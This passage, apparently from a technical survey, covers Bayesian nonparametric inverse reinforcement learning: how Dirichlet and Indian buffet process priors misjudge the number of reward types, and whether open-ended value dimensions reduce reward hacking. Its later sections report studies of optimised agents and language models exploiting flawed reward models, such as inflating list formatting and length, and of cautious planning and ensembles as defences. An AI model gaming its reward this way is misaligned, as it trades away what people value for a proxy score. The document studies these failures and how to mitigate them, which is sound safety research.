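| One reward in several suitable environments | Up to a constant, unless some variable is beyond the agent's control | One, by assumption | No | No |
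| One person's noisy comparisons, β known | Differences between the options compared | One, by assumption | No | No |
| One person's data with a fixed list of independent features | As in the rows above | One, by assumption | The number of nonzero weights on that list | Yes, from the list |
| Plenty of data from each of many identified people | As above, for each person | Yes, for types that behave differently | A lower bound | No; sparsity or non-negativity can sometimes fix the axes but not name them |
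| Anonymous rankings of m options | For each group, if m is large enough | Not guaranteed for k types if m ≤ 2k − 1 | At most a lower bound | No |
| Anonymous pairs | Not even which option has the higher average | Not without further assumptions | No | No |

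## Checking how far the prior and the behaviour model set the answer

A particular model may never find the number of reward types, even where unlimited data would determine it. The prior on groupings can make the model keep adding small groups however much data it gets, and a wrong assumption about how people act on their rewards can make one person look like several. Most theorems on these problems concern mixtures of normal distributions, but some carry over to rewards.

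### A single group that will not stay whole

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A Simple Example of Dirichlet Process Mixture Inconsistency*, consider data drawn from a single standard normal distribution. The model is a DP mixture with normal components of variance 1, a standard normal base distribution for their means, and α = 1. The right answer is one cluster, but the posterior probability of one cluster goes to zero as the number of observations grows.

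Under the restaurant rule, the grouping that puts all n observations together has prior probability 1/n. Each grouping that leaves exactly one observation in a cluster of its own has prior probability 1/(n(n − 1)). There are n such groupings, so their total probability is 1/(n − 1). One cluster plus a stray observation is therefore slightly more probable under the prior than one cluster containing everything.

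The data do little to correct this. Moving an observation x from a large cluster to a cluster of its own multiplies the likelihood by about

exp(x²/4) / √2

This ratio is 0.71 for an observation at the centre and 1.92 for one two standard deviations out. Its average over standard normal data is 1, so the posterior odds of one stray against none approach 1 to 1. The same calculation gives odds of about 1/2 for a stray pair, 1/3 for a stray trio, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without bound, so the posterior probability of a single cluster approaches zero. With a different α, every term is multiplied by α.

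Miller and Harrison's *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor Process Mixtures for the Number of Components* (2013) traces the problem to the prior on group sizes given the number of groups, rather than to the expected number of groups, which grows with the sample under a DP. If n demonstrations form two groups, the prior probability of sizes a and n − a is proportional to 1/(a(n − a)), whatever α is. With 100 demonstrations, the smaller group has a single member 20% of the time and at most five members 45% of the time, so the prior penalises small extra groups very little.

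The Pitman-Yor process generalises the DP by adding a discount σ. The next customer joins an occupied table of m customers with weight m − σ and starts a new table with weight ϑ + σt, where t is the number of occupied tables and ϑ plays the part of α. A positive discount produces even more small tables than the DP does. Miller and Harrison proved that for this whole family, the posterior probability of the true number of groups does not converge to 1, which is a weaker result than convergence to 0. The one exception is a version with a negative discount that caps the number of groups at N, which can be right only if N is the true number.

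Many researchers ignore tiny clusters when they count. Guha, Ho and Nguyen (2019) proved that one way of merging small clusters recovers the true number, but it relies on a convergence rate they worked out for normal mixtures. A Boltzmann reward model would need its own rate.

Miller and Harrison see this more as a misuse of the DP than a defect in it. A DP mixture estimates the overall distribution of the data very well, since a few tiny extra groups barely change the estimate. Reporting the number of groups also makes sense if the population has no fixed number of types and new ones keep turning up. That may be true of people's values, but researchers test these models by simulating two or three types and checking whether the model finds them.

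### Do trajectories meet the conditions?

The theorem needs a condition on the prior and another on the likelihood. For at least a fixed share of the observations, moving an observation into its own group must lower the likelihood by at most a constant factor c. This holds if an observation has finitely many possible values and the model gives each one a positive probability.

Miller and Harrison do not discuss demonstrations, but their result applies to demonstrations of a fixed length in a finite MDP, because there are finitely many possible trajectories and the Boltzmann rule gives a positive probability to every one that the environment allows. DPM-BIRL with a fixed α therefore cannot converge on the true number of reward types, even if all its other assumptions are correct.

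For long demonstrations, this may take far more data than is available. The average factor is still 1, as in the normal example, but nearly all of that average now comes from very rare trajectories. Suppose a typical trajectory is 1,000 times less likely under a random reward from the base distribution than under its own group's reward. A 40-step demonstration reaches that factor if its log-likelihood is lower by 0.17 per action under the random reward. Until one of the rare trajectories turns up, the odds that a given group has lost a stray are only about α/1,000.

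When each person supplies only one comparison, however, extra groups will appear early, because moving one person's answer into a new group changes the likelihood by a factor as close to 1 as those in the normal example. If a group prefers x to y 73% of the time, the move multiplies the likelihood by 0.68 or 1.86, depending on the answer.

### Letting alpha vary, or giving the number its own prior

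The inconsistency results assume a fixed α. *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures* (Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues, 2022) showed that a prior on α can remove the inconsistency. With a fixed α, the posterior odds of t + 1 groups against t are α times a quantity that depends on the data but not on α. With a prior, α is replaced in this product by its average given t groups, which shrinks in proportion to 1/log n.

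The posterior mean of α shrinks slowly as demonstrations are added. With an exponential prior of mean 1 on α and all demonstrations in a single group, it is about 0.25 for 20 demonstrations and 0.12 for 1,000. The odds of two groups over one are then about a quarter of what they would be with α fixed at 1 for 20 demonstrations, and about an eighth for 1,000.

The shrinking factor applies to any likelihood, but Ascolani and colleagues proved full consistency only in narrow cases. Their main theorem requires each group's distribution to be positive on a bounded interval and zero outside it, and these intervals must not overlap. A Boltzmann behaviour model never satisfies this, because it gives every possible trajectory some probability under every reward function. The prior on α must also have a thin enough tail. In one worked example with uniform distributions, a gamma prior with a rate of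 at least 38 is sufficient. An exponential prior with a rate of 38 has a mean of 0.026, which very strongly favours a single group.

A more direct response is to put a prior on the number of types, which gives a mixture of finite mixtures. *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components* (Miller and Harrison, 2015) shows that this model also has a restaurant rule. A table with m customers has weight m + γ, where γ is a parameter usually set to 1, and the weight of a new table depends on the prior, the number of customers and the number of tables. For a geometric prior with parameter 0.1 and two occupied tables, a new table has a weight of about 0.8 after nine customers and 0.03 after 199, whereas under a DP its weight stays at α.

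The group sizes change as well. With γ = 1 and 100 demonstrations in two groups, all size splits are equally probable, so the smaller group has a single member 2% of the time, compared with 20% under a DP. If the components have the right form and the mixture is identifiable, the posterior converges to the true number of components, as Agostino Nobile showed in 1994. Most samplers for DP mixtures need only small changes, although moves that reassign one demonstration at a time get stuck more often because the prior makes the small intermediate groups improbable. The lower prior probability of small groups is a drawback if rare types matter. For one driver with unusual values among 200, the evidence has to overcome a much stronger prior than under a DP.

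### When the component model is slightly wrong

Nobile's result requires components of exactly the right form. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components* that even the slightest error in that form overturns it. Suppose the true distribution is not a finite mixture of the assumed components, but such mixtures can approximate it arbitrarily closely. Then, under mild conditions on the components, the posterior probability of any given finite number of components goes to zero as data accumulate, so the model keeps adding components.

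The proof starts from the fact that, with enough data, the posterior concentrates on mixtures very close to the true distribution. If that distribution is not itself a finite mixture, mixtures of at most three components cannot get arbitrarily close to it. The posterior probability of three or fewer components therefore goes to zero as data accumulate, and the same argument applies to any larger fixed number. Setting an upper limit in the prior does not solve the problem, because the posterior then typically concentrates on the limit.

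In simulations, Cai and colleagues fitted normal mixtures to between 50 and 10,000 data points. When the data came from one or two normal distributions, the posterior concentrated on the right number of components. When the data came from Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, the inferred number kept rising as data were added. It also rose when only 1% of the data came from a Laplace distribution. Using gene measurements from about 3,000 mouse brain cells, they inferred the accepted number of cell types from a subset of 100 cells, but more types as the subsets grew.

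The theorem does not strictly cover fixed-length demonstrations in a finite MDP, because it requires mixtures to be identifiable for any number of components, which is impossible with finitely many outcomes. Any distribution that some mixture of Boltzmann policies can match needs no more components than there are possible trajectories. But this limit is far too high to be useful, since an agent with five actions can produce about 9 × 10²⁷ sequences of 40 actions. Below the limit, additional reward functions can still improve the fit if people do not quite follow the Boltzmann rule.

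In *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*, Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022) compared the two sources of error at realistic sample sizes. They simulated 50 data sets of 10,000 points from four normal clusters and fitted a DP mixture with an exponential prior on α. The posterior often favoured more than four clusters, but the extra ones were small and varied from sample to sample. The grouping with the smallest average variation of information had exactly four clusters every time.

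They then fitted a model whose clusters could not be tilted, although one of the true clusters was. The same summary now gave seven clusters in most data sets, because the model covered the tilted cluster with four upright ones. The model cannot fit the data without these extra clusters, so they appear in nearly every posterior sample and no summary removes them. (The covariance matrix printed for the tilted cluster describes a circle, which has no tilt, so it must contain a misprint.)

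Chaumeny and colleagues also analysed 3,005 mouse brain cells with seven known types, using ten genes. "Full" components can be tilted and "diagonal" ones cannot:

| Components | Prior | Most probable number | Number in the summary grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | On a finite number | 8 | 9 |
| Full | DP | 8 | 8 |
| Diagonal | On a finite number | 16 | 14 |
| Diagonal | DP | 18 | 15 |

Switching the prior changes the inferred number of clusters by two at most, while switching the component distribution roughly doubles it. Chaumeny and colleagues recommend the finite prior but expect earlier DP analyses to be mostly sound. They note that misspecified models tend to split true clusters, and that the resulting clusters can still be interpreted. They tested only normal distributions and one kind of error. In a reward model, the Boltzmann likelihood takes the place of the normal distribution,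 so the behaviour model probably deserves more attention than the prior.

### What the buffet prior assumes about features

In an IBP, α controls both the expected total number of features and the average number per object, so a modeller cannot set them separately. Suppose a modeller believes that people hold about three values each, from a shared set of six. Matching the first belief requires α = 3, but the expected total among 100 people would then be 15.6 values.

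Doshi-Velez and Williamson (2015), in *Restricted Indian Buffet Processes*, explain that the number of features per object in an Indian buffet process (IBP) follows a Poisson distribution because an object acquires each feature independently of the others. The common two- and three-parameter versions of the IBP keep this property. The restricted IBP lets the user choose any distribution for the number of features per object, such as one that fixes it at three or excludes zero. One can sample from it by drawing objects from an ordinary IBP and keeping each with a probability that depends on how many features it has.

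The rejected objects have to stay in the running totals, because otherwise the probabilities would depend on the order of the objects. Doshi-Velez and Williamson show this for the case where every object must have exactly one feature. At α = 1, without the rejected objects in the totals, the probability that the second object shares the first one's feature and the third has a new one is 2/21. The probability that the second has a new feature and the third shares the first one's is 3/24.

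*The convergent Indian buffet process* (Ohn, 2022) limits the expected number of features by drawing the number available from a Poisson distribution with mean γ. Each feature has its own probability, drawn from a beta distribution, of appearing in any given object. As objects are added, the expected number of features in use rises towards γ but never passes it. In BNP-FIRL, where the objects are the designer's indicators, this prior would keep the expected number of composites from growing indefinitely as indicators are added.

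Ohn tested both priors on simulated data with four true factors and between 50 and 300 measured variables. The convergent prior estimated the number of factors accurately throughout, while the two-parameter IBP overestimated it, and did so more as the number of variables grew. But the settings favoured the convergent prior, whose mean was one factor, whereas the IBP's mean was about 18 factors for 50 variables and 34 for 300. An IBP with a much smaller mean would have been a fairer comparison.

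Positive results on the number of features are scarce. *Posterior Contraction Rate of Sparse Latent Feature Models with Application to Proteomics* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) proves that under an IBP prior and a mild sparsity condition, the posterior for the feature table converges to the true table, even if the table grows with the sample. This may not settle the number of features (the table's columns), just as a DP mixture can recover a distribution while adding tiny groups to it. There seems to be no such theorem for features inferred from choices or demonstrations.

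### One driver who looks like three

When people depart from the Boltzmann rule, the effect on the inferred groups can go beyond adding a few stray ones. For example, suppose a driver has a single reward function that gives 2 for taking a scenic lane and 5 for reaching her destination, with γ = 0.9. At one junction she can take a scenic lane that leads nowhere else, or a main road that reaches the destination one step later. The main road is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which is 2.5 more than the lane. At another junction she chooses between a scenic lane and a plain road, neither of which leads to the destination, so the lane is worth 2 more.

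On some days she drives carefully, with β = 1. On others she is tired, and β falls to 0.2. On others she is distracted and considers only the reward of the next step, so the main road looks worthless to her. An analyst who assumes β = 1 and full planning throughout would learn the following rewards from plenty of data:

| Her state | Takes main road over scenic lane | Takes scenic lane over plain road | Learned value of scenic lane | Learned value of destination |
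|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 92% | 88% | 2 | 5 |
| Tired | 62% | 60% | 0.4 | 1 |
| Distracted | 12% | 88% | 2 | 0 |

The model infers three reward types when there is only one. It also gets the number of value dimensions wrong on the days when the woman is distracted and appears to care only about scenery.

Three groups, the wrong answer, comes out much more probable than one. Suppose there are ten drives of each kind and each drive passes both junctions ten times. Splitting the 30 drives into three groups raises the log-likelihood by about 91 on average, while at α = 1 it lowers the log of the DP prior by about 33. The two extra sets of weights also carry a penalty, but a smaller one. The gain in log-likelihood and the drop in the log prior both grow roughly in proportion to the number of drives, so more data makes the wrong answer more certain.

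A prior on a finite number of types would not help. The drives come from three different Boltzmann policies, so a consistent method will find three types, which matches the number of behaviours but not the number of reward functions.

The tired type does little harm, because its weights are the careful type's weights divided by five and lead to the same best route. An agent that acted on the distracted type would ignore the destination even if it were right next to the junction. If the driver's attention lapsed halfway through a drive, a model of successive goals could wrongly infer a change of goal.

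Researchers have long known that the standard behaviour models are wrong for people, but few have studied the consequences. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) set out to characterise the errors that each model can tolerate. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) worked out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before the error in the reward exceeds a given size. It covered perfect optimality, the Boltzmann rule and maximum entropy, and concluded that a very mild departure can cause a very large error. These results concern one reward function at a time. In a model that also infers the number of types, such errors can create extra types when different demonstrations depart from the assumed behaviour model in different ways.

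### Checks, and what each can miss

Varying α is the easiest check, and it does not require new runs if the original run held α fixed. Apart from a constant, α enters the posterior only as one factor of α per group. An analyst can therefore convert a histogram of the number of groups from one α to another by multiplying the bar for k groups by (new α / old α)ᵏ and renormalising. Suppose 300 of 400 samples at α = 1 have two groups and 100 have three. At α = 5, the weights are 300 × 25 and 100 × 125, so the probability of two groups falls from 75% to 37.5%. The same rule applies to the number of features under an IBP. Reweighting cannot estimate the probability of group or feature counts the sampler never visited, so a large change in α still needs a new run.

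The base distribution can matter more than α, and analysts vary it less often. A wide, "vague" prior on the weights strongly favours few groups, because it puts little probability near the weights that would fit a new group's members. If a reward has 16 weights and the data determine them all well, making the prior on each weight ten times as wide divides the prior density near the right values by up to 10¹⁶. Lowering α from 5 to 1 divides the odds of another group by only five.

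Cai and colleagues' experiments suggest another easy check: repeating the analysis on nested subsets of, say, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations. If the inferred number keeps rising, it partly reflects the size of the sample. It could also rise because larger samples contain rare types, so one should examine the new groups.

Statisticians have proposed several ways to make the inference itself more tolerant of an inexact model. The coarsened posterior, which Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson proposed in 2019, assumes only that the data are close to something the model could have generated. In practice, the user picks a number *a* and raises the likelihood to the power *a*/(*a* + *n*), where *n* is the number of observations. However large *n* becomes, the data count for no more than *a* observations. In the driver example, splitting the drives gains about 2 units of log-likelihood per drive after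 subtracting the penalty for the grouping, so the total gain stays below about 2*a*. At *a* = 5 this is at most 10, which is probably too little to outweigh the penalty for the extra weights, so the false types disappear. But the method would also merge three people whose real values differed by the same amount.

Predictive checks compare the data with data simulated from the fitted model. They would expose the error of fitting one reward function to all the driver's days, since the real drives vary far more than the simulated ones. The model with three types would pass, because it reproduces her behaviour at both junctions perfectly. Telling the explanations apart requires a new situation, such as one where the destination is one step from the junction. The distracted driver will then choose the destination over the scenic lane 95% of the time, while the reward function learned from her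 distracted days predicts 12%.

A better behaviour model is the more fundamental remedy. Skalse and Abate describe two approaches in the literature, adding known biases by hand and trying to learn the behaviour model from data. Giving each drive its own β would merge the careful and tired types. Adding a planning horizon for each drive could merge the distracted type as well, but a driver who cares about the destination without planning would fit the data from these two junctions as well as one who plans but doesn't care about it. A model this flexible could also fit a real difference in values as a difference in planning. The prior on biases would then determine the number of types, unless the demonstrations include situations where the two explanations predict different choices.

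A cautious analyst can run all these variations and report only the types or dimensions that persist. To compare value dimensions across runs, the analyst has to match features by the states in which they are true, because their order and number will differ. In the objectworld example, the two conjunctions in the true reward would probably recur, and the ones about colour 3 probably would not. But the distracted driver's type would persist through most changes of α and every change of random seed, so the variations have to include the behaviour model and, if possible, the environment. The test can also discard a real value if only one person in the sample holds it, because a random half of the data will leave that person out half the time.

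## Why an open number of dimensions might or might not reduce reward hacking

An agent that optimises a learned reward has no reason to protect things that people care about but the reward leaves out. A fixed feature list makes such omissions likely, and a model that can add features might correct them. This is the main safety argument for letting the data determine the number of value dimensions, but it holds only under fairly demanding conditions.

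### What an omission costs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an omission leads to disaster. Their agent starts from some state of the world and keeps changing it. They assume that:

- People value L attributes of the world, and their utility is continuous and rises with each attribute.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute always uses up more of them.
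- Each attribute has a minimum.
- The agent's reward rises with J of the attributes and ignores the rest, with J smaller than L.
- The agent keeps improving its reward until it gets as close as possible to the highest feasible value.

If the process converges, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it further, use the freed resources to increase something in its reward, and score higher.

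This can be harmless if the omitted attributes matter little. The main theorem covers cases where moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or bad. Formally, for every u, the feasible states with utility of at least u form a closed and bounded set. Diminishing returns are a typical reason for this. In these cases, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, an agent with any incomplete reward eventually pushes utility to or below any given level, however low.

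Suppose a city divides a budget of 100 between short trips and quiet roads. The residents' utility is log(short) + log(quiet), but the planner's reward includes only log(short).

| Spent on short trips | Spent on quiet roads | Planner's reward | Residents' utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 3.00 | 7.38 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.50 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.00 |

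At first the planner helps, because the city was spending too little on short trips. But the last two steps add only 0.11 to the planner's reward and lower the residents' utility by 6.8. Lowering the minimum for quiet roads makes the result worse. If utility were 3 × short + quiet, spending everything on short trips would be the best policy and the omission would do no harm.

A model that added "quiet" to the reward would stop the planner at 50–50. However, the theorem applies to any J smaller than L, so a model that finds nine dimensions out of ten still lets the tenth fall to its minimum. How much partial success helps depends on how low that minimum is. In the city's case, omitting one dimension is enough to allow unlimited damage. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, by contrast, a content recommender affects four attributes, utility is their sum, and their squares can add up to at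 most 100. Omitted attributes end at zero, so final utility is 10 with one attribute in the reward, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe remedies that do not require a complete reward. If the agent keeps every omitted attribute constant, any gain in a suitably chosen reward is a real gain. If a person can also revise the reward regularly, the reward can include just two attributes at a time, the ones for which extra resources currently do the most and the least good. This process leads to the best possible state when utility is concave and costs are convex, but someone has to know all the attributes to choose the right two.

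### Unseen and inexpressible dimensions

A model can add a dimension only if the user's indicators can express it and the data vary along it. If the user supplied no indicator for gravel, for example, no posterior sample gives gravel a weight, and all the samples can have similar rewards that are badly wrong. If the indicator exists but the demonstrations took place where there was no gravel, the likelihood does not depend on gravel's weight. With independent priors, the posterior for that weight then equals the prior, so the weight at least varies across samples.

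BNP-FIRL behaves this way for combinations of features too. If "fast and on gravel" is never true in the training environment, adding that composite feature leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the sampler accepts it with whatever weight it drew from the prior. Some posterior samples will therefore put a random weight on driving fast on gravel. Whether that weight affects the agent depends on how it plans.

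### Average and cautious planning

Suppose a car can take a familiar road worth 8 or a gravel shortcut worth 10 + w, where w is the unknown weight on gravel. The prior on w is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 4, and no demonstration has changed it.

| Planning rule | Familiar road | Shortcut | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 8 | 10 | Shortcut |
| 5% quantile | 8 | 3.4 | Familiar road |
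| Lowest of 100 posterior samples | 8 | about 0 | Familiar road |

With a linear reward, maximising the average is the same as planning with the mean weights. The mean weight on gravel is zero, so gravel does not affect the decision, even with a standard deviation of 400. Maximising any quantile below 31% favours the familiar road.

Ramachandran and Amir proved that averaging minimises the expected loss if the prior is right. Under this prior, gravel is equally likely to be good or bad. Someone who expects most surprises to be bad could choose a prior that reflects that. With a mean of −3 for w, the shortcut is worth 7 on average and the car stays on the familiar road. Choi and Kim's taxi model, which required every weight to be negative, has a prior of this kind.

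Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that several cautious rules are versions of one formula:

cautious reward = −τ log E[exp(−r / τ)]

where E averages over the uncertain reward r, and a smaller τ means more caution. As τ grows, the formula approaches the average. As τ shrinks to zero, it approaches the lowest possible reward. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2τ). The shortcut is then worth 10 − 8/τ, so the car avoids it only if τ is below 4.

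A Bayesian model is not automatically cautious. Hahami and colleagues also analysed a standard Bayesian approach to planning, in which the probability that an option counts as optimal rises exponentially with its reward. Averaging that probability over the uncertainty gives the option a value of μ + σ²/(2τ). At τ = 1 the shortcut has a value of 18, so uncertainty about gravel makes it more attractive.

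A Dirichlet process also allows for people with unfamiliar values, but in DPM-BIRL this allowance, α/(α + M), shrinks as the number of earlier trajectories, M, grows. Suppose every earlier passenger preferred the shortcut by 2 points, and a reward function drawn from the base distribution is equally likely to favour either road, with an average difference of zero. At α = 1:

| Earlier trajectories | Probability of a new reward function | Chance that the next passenger prefers the familiar road | Average advantage of the shortcut |
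|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 5% | 1.80 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.5% | 1.98 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.05% | 2.00 |

The shortcut has the better average every time. A car that took the shortcut only if the next passenger had at most a 2% chance of preferring the familiar road would stay on the familiar road after nine trajectories and take the shortcut after 99.

This is reasonable if the next passenger resembles the earlier ones. But after 99 trajectories the allowance stays at 1% even if the car moves from dry city streets to an icy mountain pass, where the earlier trips are much less informative. An Indian buffet process over people has the same property. At α = 1, the hundredth person adds 0.01 new features on average. Strong optimisation tends to lead an agent into unusual situations, where a larger allowance would be most useful.

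### How extra dimensions can hurt

A model that can add dimensions can also add spurious ones. In the objectworld example, BNP-FIRL gave a reward of 0.51 to cells far from colour 3, even though colour 3 did not matter to the expert. An agent with no good cells within reach would raise its score by moving away from colour 3, without achieving anything. This is harmless on the grid, but it can be harmful when an agent can keep increasing the spurious feature.

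Experiments with language models show how far this can go, even though their reward models have no explicit feature list. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on human comparisons and then optimised language models against them. In the data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers looked like lists. After training, around half of the assistant's answers did. In a summarisation task, the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected, but training doubled both the length of the model's summaries and the length of the longest passage they copied from the source.

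Giving a spurious feature its own weight can make it easier to exploit. Suppose long answers in the data are always informative. A single composite feature, "informative and long", rewards an answer only if it is both. Two separate features with half the weight each fit the data equally well but give half the reward to pure padding.

The number of spurious features also matters. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, studied a system that generates K candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Leaving aside any constant bias, they proved that the winner's score overstates its quality by an average of at most

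√(2v log K)

where v is the variance of the scoring error if that error is normal. Suppose each spurious feature contributes an independent error with variance 0.01. With 100 candidates, the limit is 0.61 for four such features and 1.21 for sixteen.

On the other hand, a developer can remove a spurious feature more easily once it is separate from the rest. *IR³* (2026) describes a method that splits a language model's inferred reward into a clean part and a hacking part. The developer can then optimise only the clean part, penalise the hacking part, cap the hacking part, or select and reinforce good answers that the model already produces. Separating factors also seems to help in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), where it cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.488 to 0.123 on one benchmark. However, someone still has to recognise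 a feature as a hack before removing it, and the posterior for the number of features does not identify which ones are hacks.

### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) is the clearest example of cautious planning with a reward posterior. It treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence about what she wanted, not as the definition of it. She presumably chose that function because it led to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind. If those environments contained no lava, her reward function gives no evidence about how she values lava, even if it formally gives lava a weight of zero.

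Let w̃ be the weights she wrote and φ̃ the average feature totals of an agent that optimises them in the training environment. The posterior for the intended weights w is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

where β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Z(w) adds up the same exponential over every reward she could have written, which is usually too much computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it in two ways. One is to sample some alternative rewards. The other is to pretend that the designer gave β demonstrations with feature totals φ̃ and run ordinary IRL on them.

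They tested the method on grids with dirt, grass and a target. The training grid had no lava, while 5% of the test grid was lava. In a version designed to produce reward hacking, two sensors agreed about every cell during training, but on lava one reported "target" and the other "grass". A simplified example shows why caution helps. Three ways of dividing the weight between the sensors fit the training grid equally well, and the real target costs 0.6 more to reach:

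| Possible reward | Nearby lava that sensor 1 reports as a target | Real target |
|---|---|---|
| All weight on sensor 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| All weight on sensor 2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Half on each | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Worst case | 0.0 | 0.4 |

The robot enters the lava if it plans with the average reward, but not if it plans for the worst case. The example also shows a danger in inferring the number of dimensions. A prior that favours few features will tend to produce rewards that use only one of the two sensors, since one is enough to explain the training data. The full set of posterior samples still contains both possibilities, but an analyst who keeps only the most probable sample gets a reward that relies on a single sensor.

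Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their cautious robot entered lava less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It did so even when the designer had built no indicator for lava and the robot had only 50 raw measurements of each cell. The task was much harder for every method when the reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for a target.

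Planning worked better when the worst case was taken separately at each step rather than once for a whole route, because a single pessimistic sample per terrain type was then enough. The worst case also has to be measured against a reference point. Otherwise, an action whose features are all zero always has a worst case of zero, and the robot will choose it unless the alternative is better under every sample. Typical behaviour in the training environment worked best as the reference point.

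A robot that is cautious enough to avoid unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer further questions will be essential. The prior also has to include something close to the true reward.

Later work was not always as cautious. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) combines rewards that a designer wrote separately for different environments, but it plans with the average and acknowledges that this ignores uncertainty. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as choosing actions whose reward varies little across the posterior. Low variance alone is not enough, because an action that is certain to have a very low reward also has no variance.

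### Ensembles and their shared errors

Sampling from a posterior over large neural reward models is impractical, so developers often train several models and measure uncertainty by how much they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and treated the scores of a much larger reward model as the true reward. They compared three ways of combining the five scores, which were taking the mean, taking the lowest, and taking the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

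With a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong, picking the best of up to 12,500 answers by mean score eventually lowered the true score, but picking by either cautious rule did not. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the problem but removed it only when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. Without an ensemble, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

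Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion with human comparisons. Ensembles did better than single models, especially when their members differed in pretraining as well as fine-tuning. But the lists and the long summaries appeared even with these more diverse ensembles, because all the members had learned to give them high scores. A judge model that had not trained on the same comparisons also detected more hacking than one that had.

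Afrin and Shihab's analysis explains this limit. If J judges make errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean error is

σ² (1/J + ρ (J − 1)/J)

With ρ = 0.5, five judges reduce the variance to 0.6σ², and adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.5σ². No one can measure the shared error from the judges' scores alone, because adding some amount to an answer's true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting a shared error therefore requires outside evidence of quality or further assumptions.

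Samples from a DP or IBP posterior are also an ensemble, and they share a feature list and a behaviour model. If that list is missing an indicator, all the samples will be wrong in the same way, so a cautious rule that relies on their disagreement will not detect the problem.

In Afrin and Shihab's test on real models, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score from five judges gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the 32. Panels of five beat single judges by an average of 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). No other way of combining the scores, including taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement, clearly beat the mean. The test was small, and the language model solved only 3% of problems per attempt, so larger models could give different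 results.

Other recent methods look for better measures of uncertainty. Ensembles are expensive, and *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes a cheaper estimate that works with a single trained reward model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty from how unusual a response is:

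penalty = √B √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h)

where h lists the response's internal features, Σ is their covariance in ordinary responses, and B limits how wrong the learned weights can be on those responses. With a single feature at h = 2, the penalty is 2√B if the feature normally has a standard deviation of 1, and 20√B if it normally has a standard deviation of 0.1. This is closer to what an unseen value dimension needs than ensemble disagreement is, since the penalty is largest for features that hardly varied before. It still cannot register anything that the features do not record.

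*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) combines disagreement within an ensemble with simulated disagreement among people, and scales down an action's score as the total grows. Such a rule only works with positive scores, because shrinking a negative score towards zero raises the score of an uncertain action.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) also reports that more conservative training on stored data can lead to more hacking once a model starts learning online. When the online stage maximises an ensemble's mean score, the model quickly finds responses that only some members score too highly.

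### What the tests of DP and IBP models measure

The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) emphasises that a good fit to preference data does not guarantee good results when the reward is optimised. No preprint seems to report testing a reward model with a Dirichlet process or Indian buffet process prior for reward hacking. The claim that these priors reduce hacking therefore rests on the argument about omitted attributes, without direct experimental support.

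The classic tests involve optimisation, because the EVD is measured on the best policy for the learned reward. But in Choi and Kim's EVD tests of DPM-BIRL, the true reward is linear in the features given to the model, so the learned weights can be wrong, but no valued attribute is missing for the optimiser to sacrifice. In the objectworld tests of BNP-FIRL, the supplied indicators can also express the true reward exactly, and the new grids contain the same kinds of objects. For *Mario Bros*, Choi and Kim ran the learned rewards on 20 random levels, which could have revealed loopholes, but they reported only how often the agents collected coins and killed enemies. Katupilla and Lakshminath measured grouping, weight error and running time.

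A proper test would vary the strength of optimisation and track the true reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes: the true reward can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. The city planner's budget is an example of the second.

The highway with police cars would be a cheap place to run such a test. An experimenter could generate between one and 10,000 routes, select the one with the highest learned reward and calculate its true reward, under three conditions:

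| Condition | What should help |
|---|---|
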